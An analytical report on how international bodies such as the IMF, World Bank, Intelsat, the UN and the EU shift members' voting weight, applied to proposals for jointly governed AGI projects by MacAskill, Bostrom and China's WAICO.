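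Of the three, only the Contingent Reserve Arrangement does the same job as the IMF, and it depends on the IMF. A member can draw just 30 percent of its limit without also having an IMF programme. Brazil's limit is $18 billion, so on its own it could get:

0.30 × 18 = $5.4 billion

Argentina owed the IMF more than seven times as much in 2022. An older East Asian reserve pool has a similar link to the IMF, though members can draw 40 percent without IMF involvement. AMRO's *Members and Voting Power* (2026) shows that China (including Hong Kong) and Japan have equal votes in that pool, at 28.41 percent each, which is very different from their IMF shares. Neither fund made a crisis loan in its first ten years. Both cases support Lipscy's view that crisis lending is hard to move away from the IMF.

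### Did the delay cause them, and did they win votes?

The delay in Congress was at most part of the reason these bodies were created. BRICS leaders asked their finance ministers to study a new bank in March 2012, seven months before the IMF reform was due. China proposed the AIIB in October 2013, when the reform was a year late, but according to Wang and Sampson it had been urging the World Bank to keep financing infrastructure since 1997. More votes at the IMF would not have provided that financing. There is a stronger case that the delay led to the reserve fund, because at the summit where the BRICS countries signed its treaty, their leaders complained that the 2010 reform was still not in force. The delay surely made all three projects easier to justify, but some version of the two banks would probably exist without it.

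There is no good evidence that the new bodies won their founders more votes in the IMF. Members agreed in 2010, before any of the three existed, to the shares that took effect in 2016, and no share has changed since. At most, competition from China may have led Congress to approve the new shares sooner. The evidence for that is mainly the timing, and Congress also got conditions of its own in the same bill.

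The evidence from the World Bank is slightly better. Wang and Sampson think the two new banks "quite possibly" prompted the World Bank to carry out a delayed voting reform in 2016, and the 2018 reform gave China another 1.26 points. But the next review, in 2020, changed nothing, even though China's alternatives were well established by then.

China did better on policy than on voting power. After the AIIB opened, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank put more money into infrastructure, and the World Bank gave borrowers more freedom to apply their own environmental and social rules. The AIIB does compete with the World Bank for borrowers. Huikuri and Shim (2026) examined all 354 AIIB projects and found that the AIIB favours countries that have already borrowed from the World Bank. Wang and Sampson argue that policy was easier to change because one member can gain voting power only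 if others lose it, whereas the World Bank can fund more roads without any member losing out.

New banks also give their founders less independence than their voting rules suggest. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the New Development Bank and the AIIB suspended new business in Russia, even though it was a founding member of both. The banks borrow on international markets and probably feared losing access to Western investors.

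### Nobody can found a second Security Council

Brazil, Germany, India and Japan could create their own security council, but its decisions would bind only the countries that joined. It could not legally authorise war, because the UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Kruck and Zangl cite Lipscy's finding that Japan's campaign for a permanent seat suffered because Japan had no other venue to which it could threaten to move.

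States sometimes act without the Council, as NATO did when it bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, but this option is mostly open to countries with powerful armed forces, including several permanent members. West African states did it in 1990, when they sent troops to Liberia without prior authorisation, and the Council later commended them. The Ezulwini Consensus calls for allowing approval "after the fact" in urgent cases. This would give African governments more freedom to act, though the Council would still make the final decision.

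The General Assembly is the nearest thing to an alternative. Under the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, it can meet in emergency session when a veto stops the Security Council from acting, and recommend collective action, including the use of force. Any nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call the session, and no veto applies. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Russia ignored the demand, which it could do because the Assembly's resolutions on such matters aren't binding.

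Since April 2022, General Assembly Resolution 76/262 has required the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of a veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the same situation. Liechtenstein proposed the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. At the first debate, in June 2022, China and Russia explained why they had vetoed new sanctions on North Korea, but the sanctions stayed blocked. Russia and the United States have kept using their vetoes, and nobody has shown that the rule prevented one. The rule appeals to other states because they could adopt it without amending the Charter, so no permanent member had to ratify it.

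The Assembly has more power over privileges that the Charter doesn't guarantee. Britain always had a judge on the International Court of Justice until 2017. Candidates for the court need a majority in both the Assembly and the Council, and no state has a veto. The Council preferred the British candidate, but the Assembly kept voting for India's, and Britain eventually withdrew.

### Withholding money and cooperation

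Japan and Germany once looked well placed to bargain with money. Lipscy notes that in 2010 they paid about 20 percent of the UN's regular budget between them, while China paid 3.2 percent and Russia 1.6 percent. Japan tried both threats and offers of support in its campaign for a permanent seat, according to Kruck and Zangl, but neither worked. Withholding its UN dues would have been risky, since a member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The opportunity has since shrunk, because Japan and Germany now pay less than 13 percent together, while China pays about 20 percent.

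Leaving altogether has a poor record. Brazil gained nothing by quitting the League of Nations. In 1984 the United States, the largest contributor to the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, demanded more say for the countries that paid most, and left when the other members refused. According to Lipscy, serious reform came only in 1999, and the United States stayed away for nearly twenty years.

African governments had more success in 1998, with the same three Council seats, by threatening to ignore a Council decision. The Council had imposed sanctions on Libya to make it hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In June the Organisation of African Unity, the African Union's predecessor, announced that its members would stop enforcing the flight ban in September unless Britain and the United States agreed to a trial in a neutral country. In August the two governments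 accepted a trial in the Netherlands. They had other reasons to compromise, including pressure from the victims' families, but sanctions that some fifty states openly disregarded would have had little effect. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions.

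## Which international bodies adjust their members' weight, and how?

Under-represented states have gained few extra votes through threats and rival institutions. But some bodies routinely change their members' weight, through founding terms that are meant to be temporary, formulas that reset shares automatically, seats reserved for whoever meets a criterion, or scheduled reviews. These methods have very different records, largely because they differ in what happens when members can't agree.

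### Founding terms that were meant to be temporary

Intelsat was a consortium that owned satellites carrying international telephone calls and television. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in August 1964, when American satellite technology was far ahead of everyone else's. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Washington wanted a quick success in the space race. The United States got a fast agreement on favourable terms, and in return it promised to renegotiate them later.

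The 1964 text, UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists a quota for each of 19 members. The quota set both a member's votes and its share of the costs. The United States had 61.0 percent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Canada 3.75. (Forethought gives the American figure as 60.1, but the listed quotas add up to 100 only with 61.0.) Countries that joined later would dilute everyone's quota, but together they could hold no more than 17 percent. The American share therefore could not fall below:

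61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6 percent

The United States could carry an ordinary decision with its own votes. For fourteen important matters, such as budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it needed another 12.5 votes from other members. If they had not agreed on some of these within 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly that many between them:

3.75 + 2.75 + 2.0 = 8.5

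At first, therefore, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it, as long as those three countries sided with the United States. Once new members diluted the three countries' quotas, the United States needed at least one more partner.

The agreement also set a timetable for replacing itself. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the US government had to convene a conference within three months of the report. Members would then try to bring the new terms into force by January 1970. But the interim terms would last until permanent ones replaced them, so delay suited the United States.

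The conference opened in February 1969. COMSAT (1978), the company that represented the United States in Intelsat, reports that virtually all of the 68 member countries attended. They took two and a half years to finish a text. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) then needed approval from the governments of two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so it could have kept its majority indefinitely by refusing to sign, but it was among the first to sign. The new terms took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late. The United States lost its majority and, after a transition, COMSAT's role as manager of the system.

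The promise of 1964 partly explains this, since American officials had expected the permanent terms to be less favourable. They also needed foreign cooperation, because a satellite is of little use without ground stations in other countries. Money probably mattered too. Under the interim terms, members had to pay their share of only the first $200 million of costs, and anything beyond that was voluntary. The permanent agreement gave the United States fewer votes but obliged every member to contribute its share of the capital for a bigger system, up to a ceiling that began at $500 million.

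The 1964 agreement also required the US government to convene the conference, whereas the UN Charter only put a proposal to hold a review conference on the General Assembly's agenda.

### Shares that follow use

The permanent treaty, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), replaced negotiated quotas with a rule that each member's investment share would equal its percentage of all use of the satellites, with a minimum of 0.05 percent. Intelsat measured use by the charges each member had paid over the previous six months and reset the shares every year on 1 March. Members did not have to vote on the new shares, and no parliament had to ratify them.

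At every reset, Intelsat members whose shares had grown bought the difference, at a set valuation, from members whose shares had shrunk. If Intelsat's assets were worth $500 million, for example, a member that went from 2 to 3 percent would pay $5 million. A country whose share shrank at least got its capital back, which never happens when an IMF member's share falls. A member that did not want to pay for a larger share could ask for a smaller one if others would take up the difference.

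Votes on Intelsat's board of governors mostly followed these shares, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the total. The other governors divided any excess equally. If the United States had 50 percent and there were 20 other governors, each of them would gain half a percentage point. A governor with 2 percent would then have 2.5 percent, and one with 10 percent would have 10.5 percent, so the cap helped small members most in proportion to their size.

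A member with 40 percent could still block important decisions, which normally required a two-thirds majority. To get around this, the founders had also allowed a proposal to pass if all but three of the governors voted for it, however few shares they represented. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors on its side to block a proposal.

The American share then fell from above 50 percent, where it had been until 1973, to 19 percent by 1996, according to the audit office of the US Congress, GAO (1996). That was still the largest share of any member. The share could also rise, and Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* reports a gain of about two points at one annual reset. The United States lost more than thirty points at Intelsat in 23 years, while Britain took some eighty years to lose about eleven points of IMF quota.

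The US share presumably fell mainly because other countries' traffic grew faster, but some of the decline was America's own choice. Calls between the US mainland and places such as Hawaii had added to its founding quota. In July 1976 the mainland–Hawaii traffic moved to a domestic satellite, which reduced American use of Intelsat. Under a rule like this, a member that uses the service less loses influence without anyone deciding to punish it.

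Poorer countries disliked basing shares on use. At the 1969 conference, Kuwait's delegates accepted that members with more money at stake should have more say, but calculated that this method would give fewer than ten countries more than two-thirds of the total (*Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, 1969). Their objection applies to any formula of this kind, because such formulas reward countries that can already afford the service. The treaty compensated small members a little by letting groups of five or more from the same region claim up to five seats on the board regardless of their shares, and by giving every member one vote in two other bodies. By 1992, Intelsat had 124 members and 28 governors, according to OECD figures.

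The arrangement ended in 2001, when Intelsat became a private company (GAO, *Tax Policy*, 2004). By then, fibre-optic cables and rival satellites had taken much of its business. Members had other ways to carry phone calls, so their votes in Intelsat were worth less than in 1973.

### A formula that changes bills and no votes

The United Nations also has a formula that follows economic change quickly. The General Assembly divides the regular budget among members by a *scale of assessments*, which it resets every three years. The calculation starts from each country's share of world income, averaged over recent years. Countries with heavy debts or low income per person then get discounts, and other members make up the difference. No country pays less than 0.001 percent or more than 22 percent of the budget.

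| Share of the UN regular budget | 2000 | 2010–12 | 2019–21 | 2025–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.0% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| Japan | 20.6% | 12.5% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| United States | 25.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% |

China's share has grown about twentyfold since 2000, partly because its economy grew and partly because its low-income discount shrank. Its IMF quota share nearly tripled over the same period.

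The Assembly can adopt a scale by two-thirds of the members voting, though it usually does so by consensus. Permanent members of the Security Council can't veto the scale, and governments don't have to ratify it. A new scale is much easier to agree on than a new Council seat because it redistributes payments but not votes. China's share of the payments has risen from 1 percent and Japan's has fallen, but each still has one vote in the Assembly.

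Members bargained over one of the most important numbers in the UN's formula, the maximum share of the regular budget that any one country pays. It was 25 percent until December 2000, when members lowered it to 22. The US Congress had made payment of overdue American contributions conditional on a cut. The United States produces about a quarter of world income, so the ceiling saves it money that other members have to pay. Members may still fight over a formula's limits, even when the formula can spare them a fight over every country's share.

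### How the US House made reapportionment automatic

The clearest evidence that automatic rules matter comes from a national legislature, the US House of Representatives. The Constitution requires a census every ten years and divides House seats among the states by population. Until the 1920s, though, each new division took effect only when Congress passed a law. Congress usually made these laws easier to pass by enlarging the House, so that growing states could gain seats while few others lost any.

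The 1920 census was the first to find that most Americans lived in urban areas. Many House members no longer wanted a bigger House, and with the number of seats fixed at 435, slow-growing rural states would have had to give some up. Their representatives disputed the census and stalled the reapportionment bills. It was the only time Congress failed to reapportion the House after a census. The division of seats based on the 1910 census stayed in use until the elections of 1932, although Los Angeles and Detroit more than doubled in size in the meantime.

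In June 1929 Congress made reapportionment the default. After each census, the president would send Congress a table showing how many of the 435 seats each state was due, and that division would take effect unless Congress passed a different plan. States that stood to lose seats could previously protect them by preventing a vote, but now they had to win one.

After the 1930 census, 27 US House seats moved between states. California went from 11 to 20, and 21 states lost at least one. Congress has since changed the formula and some other details, but the House has reapportioned after every census since.

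No rural state could veto the 1929 law, since Congress could pass it by ordinary majorities. The law also left out an older requirement that districts within a state have roughly equal populations. State legislatures could therefore keep giving rural voters more than their share of the state's seats, which probably made the loss easier to accept.

The European Union adopted an automatic rule even though every member had a veto. The Council of the EU, where member governments vote on laws, once gave each country a fixed number of votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) notes that these weights came from negotiation rather than any objective criterion. Germany and France each had 29 votes, although Germany had some 18 million more people. Under the Lisbon Treaty of 2007, most decisions need the support of 55 percent of the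 members, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Each country's weight now changes every year with the population figures.

Poland had 27 votes under the old system with less than half of Germany's population, and it strongly opposed the new rule. The other governments won its agreement by delaying the change until November 2014 and letting any member ask for the old rule in a particular vote until March 2017. Ministers who agreed to the loss in 2007 could expect to be out of office when it took effect.

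### Seats for the most advanced and the most industrial

Two specialised agencies reserve board seats for states that meet certain criteria, rather than naming the states in their founding treaties as the UN Charter does.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, has a board of 35. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It then adds the most advanced member from any of the agency's eight regions not represented among the ten, which usually brings the total to 13. The other 22 seats are filled by election.

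The agency's statute does not define "most advanced", so the board decides. In 1977 it dropped South Africa and designated Egypt as the leading African state. South Africa had a much stronger nuclear industry and was enriching uranium, but most members objected to apartheid. The flexible criterion let the board move a seat at a single meeting without an amendment, but did not ensure that the board followed it. South Africa returned to its place in the 1990s, after apartheid ended.

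The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, reserves ten of the 28 government seats on its governing body for members "of chief industrial importance". They are Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the UK and the US. The governing body decides which countries qualify, after an impartial committee has considered the question, and a member can appeal to the ILO's full conference. India was not on the original list in 1919, but it complained and won a seat in 1922, while still under British rule.

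In both agencies, the states already on the board decide who qualifies. They can admit a newcomer easily if the number of places grows. When China joined the IAEA in 1984, the members amended the statute to designate ten advanced states instead of nine, so no state had to leave, and the amendment took effect in 1989. Two larger changes have been much less successful.

In 1986 the ILO's conference voted to abolish the ten reserved seats on the governing body, double the body's size and elect every government member. The amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including five of the ten that hold reserved seats, so no single country can veto it, but any six of the ten can block it by not ratifying. About two-thirds of the members had ratified by 2024, but for most of that time India and Italy were the only two of the ten that had.

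The IAEA's 1999 amendment would enlarge the board from 35 to 43 seats and raise the number of designated seats to 18. Two-thirds of the members must accept it, and in the early 2020s it had roughly half of the acceptances it needed. The board and the general conference must also each approve, by 90 percent of those voting, a list that assigns every member to a region. Israel belongs geographically to the Middle East, where several governments refuse to have it in their group. A little over a tenth of the members voting can therefore hold up the reform over a dispute unrelated to nuclear technology.

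By 2025, 39 years after the ILO's vote and 26 years after the IAEA's, neither amendment had entered into force. The criteria let seats pass from one country to another, but changing the criteria or the number of seats was as hard as changing most treaty provisions.

### Five-yearly reviews at the World Bank

The World Bank's members have had to review their shareholdings every five years since 2010. They also agreed on a formula, while the IMF's members are still trying to replace theirs in their own general reviews. According to the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026), a country's economic size counts for 80 percent and its contributions to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries count for 20 percent. The formula then narrows the gaps between countries' results, as the IMF's does.

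The latest review applied this formula to all 189 members of the Bank's main lending arm and found 45 under-represented and 144 over-represented. The Bank's directors then considered 17 simulations of ways to narrow the gaps. Most involved issuing new shares, some involved using shares nobody had taken up, and one involved raising the Bank's basic votes from 5.55 to 8 percent of the total.

None of this changed anything. Issuing new shares takes 75 percent of the votes, and there was not enough support. Together the 45 under-represented countries hold 47.5 percent of the shares. If their votes are in about the same proportion, and all of them backed a plan, they would still need:

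75 − 47.5 = 27.5 points

All of those votes would have to come from countries that are over-represented under the formula. Some of them might agree, because members have promised to protect the smallest poor countries from losing voting power. But that promise would also require richer over-represented countries to give up more.

The Congressional Research Service puts the American share of the votes at 16.07 percent. An increase in basic votes requires an amendment and 85 percent of the votes, so the United States can block one alone. To block an issue of new shares, it needs allies with about another nine percent of the votes, which it could easily find among countries that would lose from the issue. The committee reported that "some shareholders" opposed any adjustment but did not name them.

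The review did produce smaller measures, including training for board officials and five more places for visiting civil servants from borrowing countries, but African members did not get another seat on the board. Low-income countries have 2 percent of the votes, while high-income countries have over 60 percent, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025).

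The 2020 review had also changed nothing, and it recommended better technical preparation for the next one (Development Committee, 2025). Officials spent three years preparing, but the next review failed too. The Bank's board now plans to strengthen the preparations for 2030, although members did not dispute the data or the formula. They knew how far each country's share was from its benchmark but could not find the votes to close the gap.

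Even an agreed change can take years to complete. Members had until 16 April 2026 to buy their shares under the 2018 reform, and a few days before the deadline the Bank was still urging as many members as possible to pay. Vestergaard and Wade write that the small gains from earlier reforms often eroded in later years.

### Why the automatic rules worked better

The table compares how weight has moved under each arrangement and who could still stop it.

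| Arrangement | Did weight move? | How fast? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's interim terms | Yes, the US lost its majority | Once, after eight and a half years | The US |
| Intelsat's use-based shares | Yes, by more than 30 points for the US | Every year | Nobody, without amending the agreement |
| UN scale of assessments | Bills only | Every three years | Just over a third of the members voting |
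| US House since 1929 | Yes, 27 seats after the first census | Every ten years | Congress, by passing another law |
| EU Council since 2014 | Yes, with population | Every year | Nobody, without amending the treaty |
| IAEA's designated seats | Occasionally | Within a year | The board |
| ILO's reserved seats | Occasionally | No schedule | The governing body or the conference |
| World Bank reviews | A little in 2018, not in the two reviews since | Every five years at most | Any group with more than 25% of votes |

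The automatic rules have the best record, but governments may accept such rules only where a loss would do them little harm. A larger share of Intelsat came with a larger bill, and a larger share of the UN budget brings only a larger bill. American states and EU members also belong to unions that give them many other benefits, and they do not expect to fight one another. None of these bodies could send troops to war against a member's wishes. It would be a mistake to expect the five permanent members to tolerate the results of using Intelsat's formula in the Security Council.

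The US House of Representatives is the best answer to this objection. The states, seats and stakes were nearly the same in 1928 and 1931. In 1928 no seat could move unless a majority acted, and none moved, while in 1931 seats would move unless a majority acted to stop it, and 27 moved. This is only one case, in a country with courts and a constitution, but the difference is hard to explain without the change in the default.

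The World Bank has regular reviews, an agreed formula and good data, which is more than the IMF has, but its members must still vote for any change the formula suggests. At Intelsat, which also had a formula, the new shares took effect on 1 March unless members rewrote the agreement.

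## How do proposals for a jointly governed AI divide the founding votes?

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), written by the philosopher Will MacAskill and published by Forethought, sets out one of the most detailed plans for an AI that several governments would own together. The plan is modelled on Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, which gave the United States a majority, rather than its permanent agreement, which based shares on use. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper's plain-English draft treaty defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, and included them so that others could judge whether such a project would work.

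### A majority for the United States

The project would have nine founding members. Five (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would join because the chip industry depends on them. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the US would refuse to admit it, and leaves out Taiwan, the largest maker of AI chips, to improve the chance that China will join later.

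Members would vote in proportion to the equity they held.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% | Apparently only if they join |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries yes, companies and individuals no |

The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. "Major decisions" would need two-thirds of the votes. These include the choice of company to build the AI, limits on the AI's basic instructions, the date of its release and any amendment of the treaty. The other members would have 48 percent between them, so they could never amend the treaty without the United States. If the United States and all eight other founders agreed, they would have:

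52 + 15 = 67 percent

That is a third of a point more than they need, so they could carry a major decision without any later member.

This assumes that every share counts towards the total, including unsold shares and those that carry no vote. The draft treaty doesn't settle the point, and it matters a great deal. If only the founders' shares counted at the start, the American share of the votes would be:

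52 / (52 + 15) = 77.6 percent

The United States could then amend the treaty by itself. A rule in MacAskill's summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree to any major decision. Six of the nine would have to agree, so any four could block it. The draft treaty omits that rule, and a government considering joining as one of the eight smaller founders should insist on adding it.

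Other countries could join easily but would struggle to gain much voting power. The draft invites every government to join, including China's, and rejecting an applicant would take a two-thirds vote. New members would buy their equity from the 23 percent set aside for them, so the American share would not shrink, whereas new members at Intelsat diluted the shares of all existing members.

Countries that stayed outside but stopped training the most advanced models would share the reserved 10 percent, half of it divided equally and half by population. India would get about 1 percent of the equity, roughly half the average for the eight smaller founders, although it has more people than all nine founders combined. The draft lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership, so India would probably receive money without a vote.

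Members would also promise not to train very large models outside the project without its approval. Non-members that broke an equivalent rule would lose their equity and be unable to trade in AI-related products. MacAskill wants this near-monopoly so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. It would also take away dissatisfied members' option of building an alternative, as dissatisfied IMF members did when they founded their own banks.

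The founders would also have a privilege that no vote could redistribute. The project would encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and give each founder a part, if engineers can make this work. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. MacAskill intends both measures to stop the United States from seizing the system once it works. Any four founders could keep the AI locked, even if they held only a few percent of the votes. A country that joined later would get no part of the weights, however much equity it bought.

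### Fixed votes with an end date

In *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar give reasons for fixing the votes. They start from a scenario they consider possible but not certain. The board of the first AGI project would decide what its AI was built to obey. If AGI soon led to far more capable systems, the project might be able to automate most of the economy and disarm other countries without a fight. A vote on the board would then amount to a vote in a world government.

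MacAskill and Hadshar argue that votes in that world should not follow population. A country could take control by multiplying its population very quickly, either by creating digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and robots to raise children. The EU can safely reset its members' voting weights by population every year because no member can double in size before the next count.

Giving every country one vote would avoid this, but around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The Americans would also be unlikely to accept it. The paper therefore favours fixed, unequal votes, while acknowledging that they could become "very disproportionate" over time.

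They address that problem with an end date. They think nobody can design a good government for such a world in advance, and that people will do it better later, with help from advanced AI. Fixed votes and an end date fit together reasonably well, because fixed votes stop members from gaming a formula during the interim period and the end date gives them a chance to correct whatever has gone out of proportion.

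The draft treaty gives members until five years after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that is sooner, to agree on permanent terms. If it was unclear whether AGI had arrived, an expert committee would decide. A member that liked the interim terms would therefore gain from a late ruling, though the 2045 deadline would still apply. The draft has no provision for members failing to agree by the deadline.

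The promise would also be weaker if the project became powerful enough to govern the world, because the member with 52 percent of the votes would have much less to fear from breaking it and less need of the others' money or chips. Most of the smaller founders' remaining bargaining power would then come from their control over the weights and the shutdown switches.

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that this scenario makes fixed votes and interim terms more desirable, but they don't claim that such a project would be best overall.

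### How far the Intelsat comparison goes

Forethought's study of Intelsat gives two main reasons for using it as a template. Intelsat showed that governments could jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value, and that the United States could gain by sharing a project it had the means to build alone. Washington chose to share before its allies had put any real pressure on it, largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War.

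Intelsat was also quick to set up, which Forethought admires. It took two years from the American law that started it to the signing of the interim agreement, partly because the United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the talks. The United States expected them to ask for one vote per country, and it wanted votes to be based on telephone traffic.

The study admits four differences between satellites and AGI:

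- The benefits of AGI could be far larger. This might make a deal easier, since even a small share would be worth a lot.
- AGI would matter more to armed forces, so governments would be less willing to share it. Forethought suggests giving founders full access to the technology and later members less.
- Private companies lead the development of AGI, whereas governments did much of the early work on satellites.
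- The United States depends more on its allies for AGI, particularly for chips and the machines that make them.

The last difference helps the allies, but perhaps not for long. Forethought notes that their leverage could fall once the United States had enough chips or could make its own. MacAskill advises the other democracies to form a bloc before they negotiate, as the Europeans did in the 1960s, and suggests that they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. That threat would be strongest before the founding, so allies that accept a small share in the hope of a larger one later may have less to bargain with when they ask for it.

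When the United States promised to renegotiate Intelsat's terms, everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought concedes that the United States may not want to make the same promise about AI if its dominance there grows. This is the weakest part of the comparison, because MacAskill and Hadshar assume a large and growing lead in their world-government scenario.

### Influence that members could buy

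In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes using ordinary company shares instead of a treaty. One or more companies would build AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy stock in them, including governments the United States regards as rivals. A country that wanted more influence could buy more shares without other governments having to vote on the change or ratify it, though Bostrom suggests a possible limit of about 20 percent for any one country.

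Influence would move freely only if the shares that carried the votes were for sale. Bostrom offers an example with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class. The other two might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and the 1,000-vote shares could go to "key parties" as founder shares. Suppose that 99 of every 100 shares carried one vote and the other carried 1,000. The owners of that one share in a hundred would have:

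1,000 / (1,000 + 99) = 91 percent of the votes

Outside investors could then buy every ordinary share and still be outvoted every time. Bostrom gives the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer votes to be widely spread. But a company with founder shares like these could protect its founders about as well as the UN Charter protects the permanent members of the Security Council.

Poorer states would have the right to buy shares but would often lack the money. One percent of a company worth $4 trillion would cost $40 billion. A country that grew rich later would have to pay whatever the shares cost by then. Bostrom's model also has no equivalent of the IMF's basic votes.

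Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have "very little influence per person" but asks what the realistic alternative is, since a project owned by the US government alone would shut out 95.8 percent of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. World stock ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, and an AI project controlled equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. Charities and governments could also buy shares for people who couldn't afford them.

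The comparison is fair, but it measures stock ownership, and founder shares would make votes much more concentrated than ownership. It also considers only open investment and a purely American project. A treaty that reserved some votes for poorer countries might do better than either, if the United States would sign it.

Some people who worry about AI risk instead object that the model would reward the founders and early investors of AI companies for work that these critics believe has made the world less safe.

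The company would have to obey the country where it was based, whoever owned the shares. Bostrom explains that in the American version, Washington could block unsafe products, halt the development of more advanced models, restrict exports and vet staff. Existing rules let it cap foreign ownership of sensitive companies, or limit foreign investors' votes and their access to information. Most of the tax on profits would also go to the United States, which Bostrom gives as a reason other governments might prefer something like Intelsat.

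"China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order", published in *India's World*, describes a small example of this power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly stopped foreign nationals from using two models made by the American company Anthropic, and lifted the restriction after the company added safeguards. A foreign government would have lost the use of the models even if it owned a large stake in the company.

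Bostrom suggests ways to constrain the host, such as signing treaties that protect investors and spreading data centres across several countries. Another is to give a group of countries digital keys and build data centres that run only while enough of those countries keep sending a signal. If nine countries held keys and any six were meant to be able to stop the machines, the data centres would need signals from at least four to run. Each country would have a fraction of a veto, regardless of how many shares it owned.

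### Objections from outside the founding group

MacAskill calls the proposed membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one country. That defense may not persuade governments outside the group. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

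Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), researchers in China and Brazil, make a related criticism in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. They compared fifteen bodies and agreements on AI and found that those led by Western countries tend to admit members that already share their values, and to concentrate on rights and safety. Six of the eight led by Western governments or their allies scored zero for attention to the gap between rich and poor countries. Their criticism is about who gets in and what the bodies work on, not founding votes, but it would still apply to MacAskill's founding group, since Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies.

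The Chinese government has set up an alternative with very different rules. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that any state may apply to join and that the members decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. Members' contributions will vary with their means, but their voting power doesn't depend on what they pay.

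WAICO can give out votes so generously because its members would have little to fight over. It will help countries train staff, align technical standards and share open-source software, but it will not build or own a powerful AI. India, the world's most populous country, belongs to neither WAICO nor MacAskill's founding group.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty meant to stop states from building AI far beyond human ability. The United States and China would be the first two members of its Executive Council. New initiatives would need consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. As in the Security Council, the veto would go to the states that could do most to wreck the agreement.

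### What a share in an advisor would control

Forethought's plan and Bostrom's are both for building general AI, which could run companies or weapons as well as answer questions, whereas a superhuman advisor would only answer questions. The closest idea in Forethought's work is a note, summarised on its series page, about limiting the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, while encouraging AI that is good at forecasting and ethical reasoning. Its author isn't sure that engineers can separate the dangerous abilities from the others.

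Much of MacAskill's plan would apply to an advisor consortium, whose members would still have to choose a developer, agree on the AI's basic instructions and decide whether anyone could have a copy of the weights. A state with its own copy would hardly need a vote. Bostrom's model applies less well, because owning shares in a company does not give anyone a right to use its products. In an advisor consortium, the most valuable part of a share would be control over who may question the AI, what they may ask and who sees the answers.

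The right to ask the advisor questions is the easiest to divide. Suppose the advisor could handle 1,000 difficult questions a day and members split them by MacAskill's percentages. The United States would get 520, and the eight other founders would average about 19 each. If the consortium then doubled its computing power and gave all the new capacity to other countries, the American share would fall to 26 percent, but the United States could still ask 520 questions a day. It would be worse off only where knowing more than others mattered, as in a trade negotiation.

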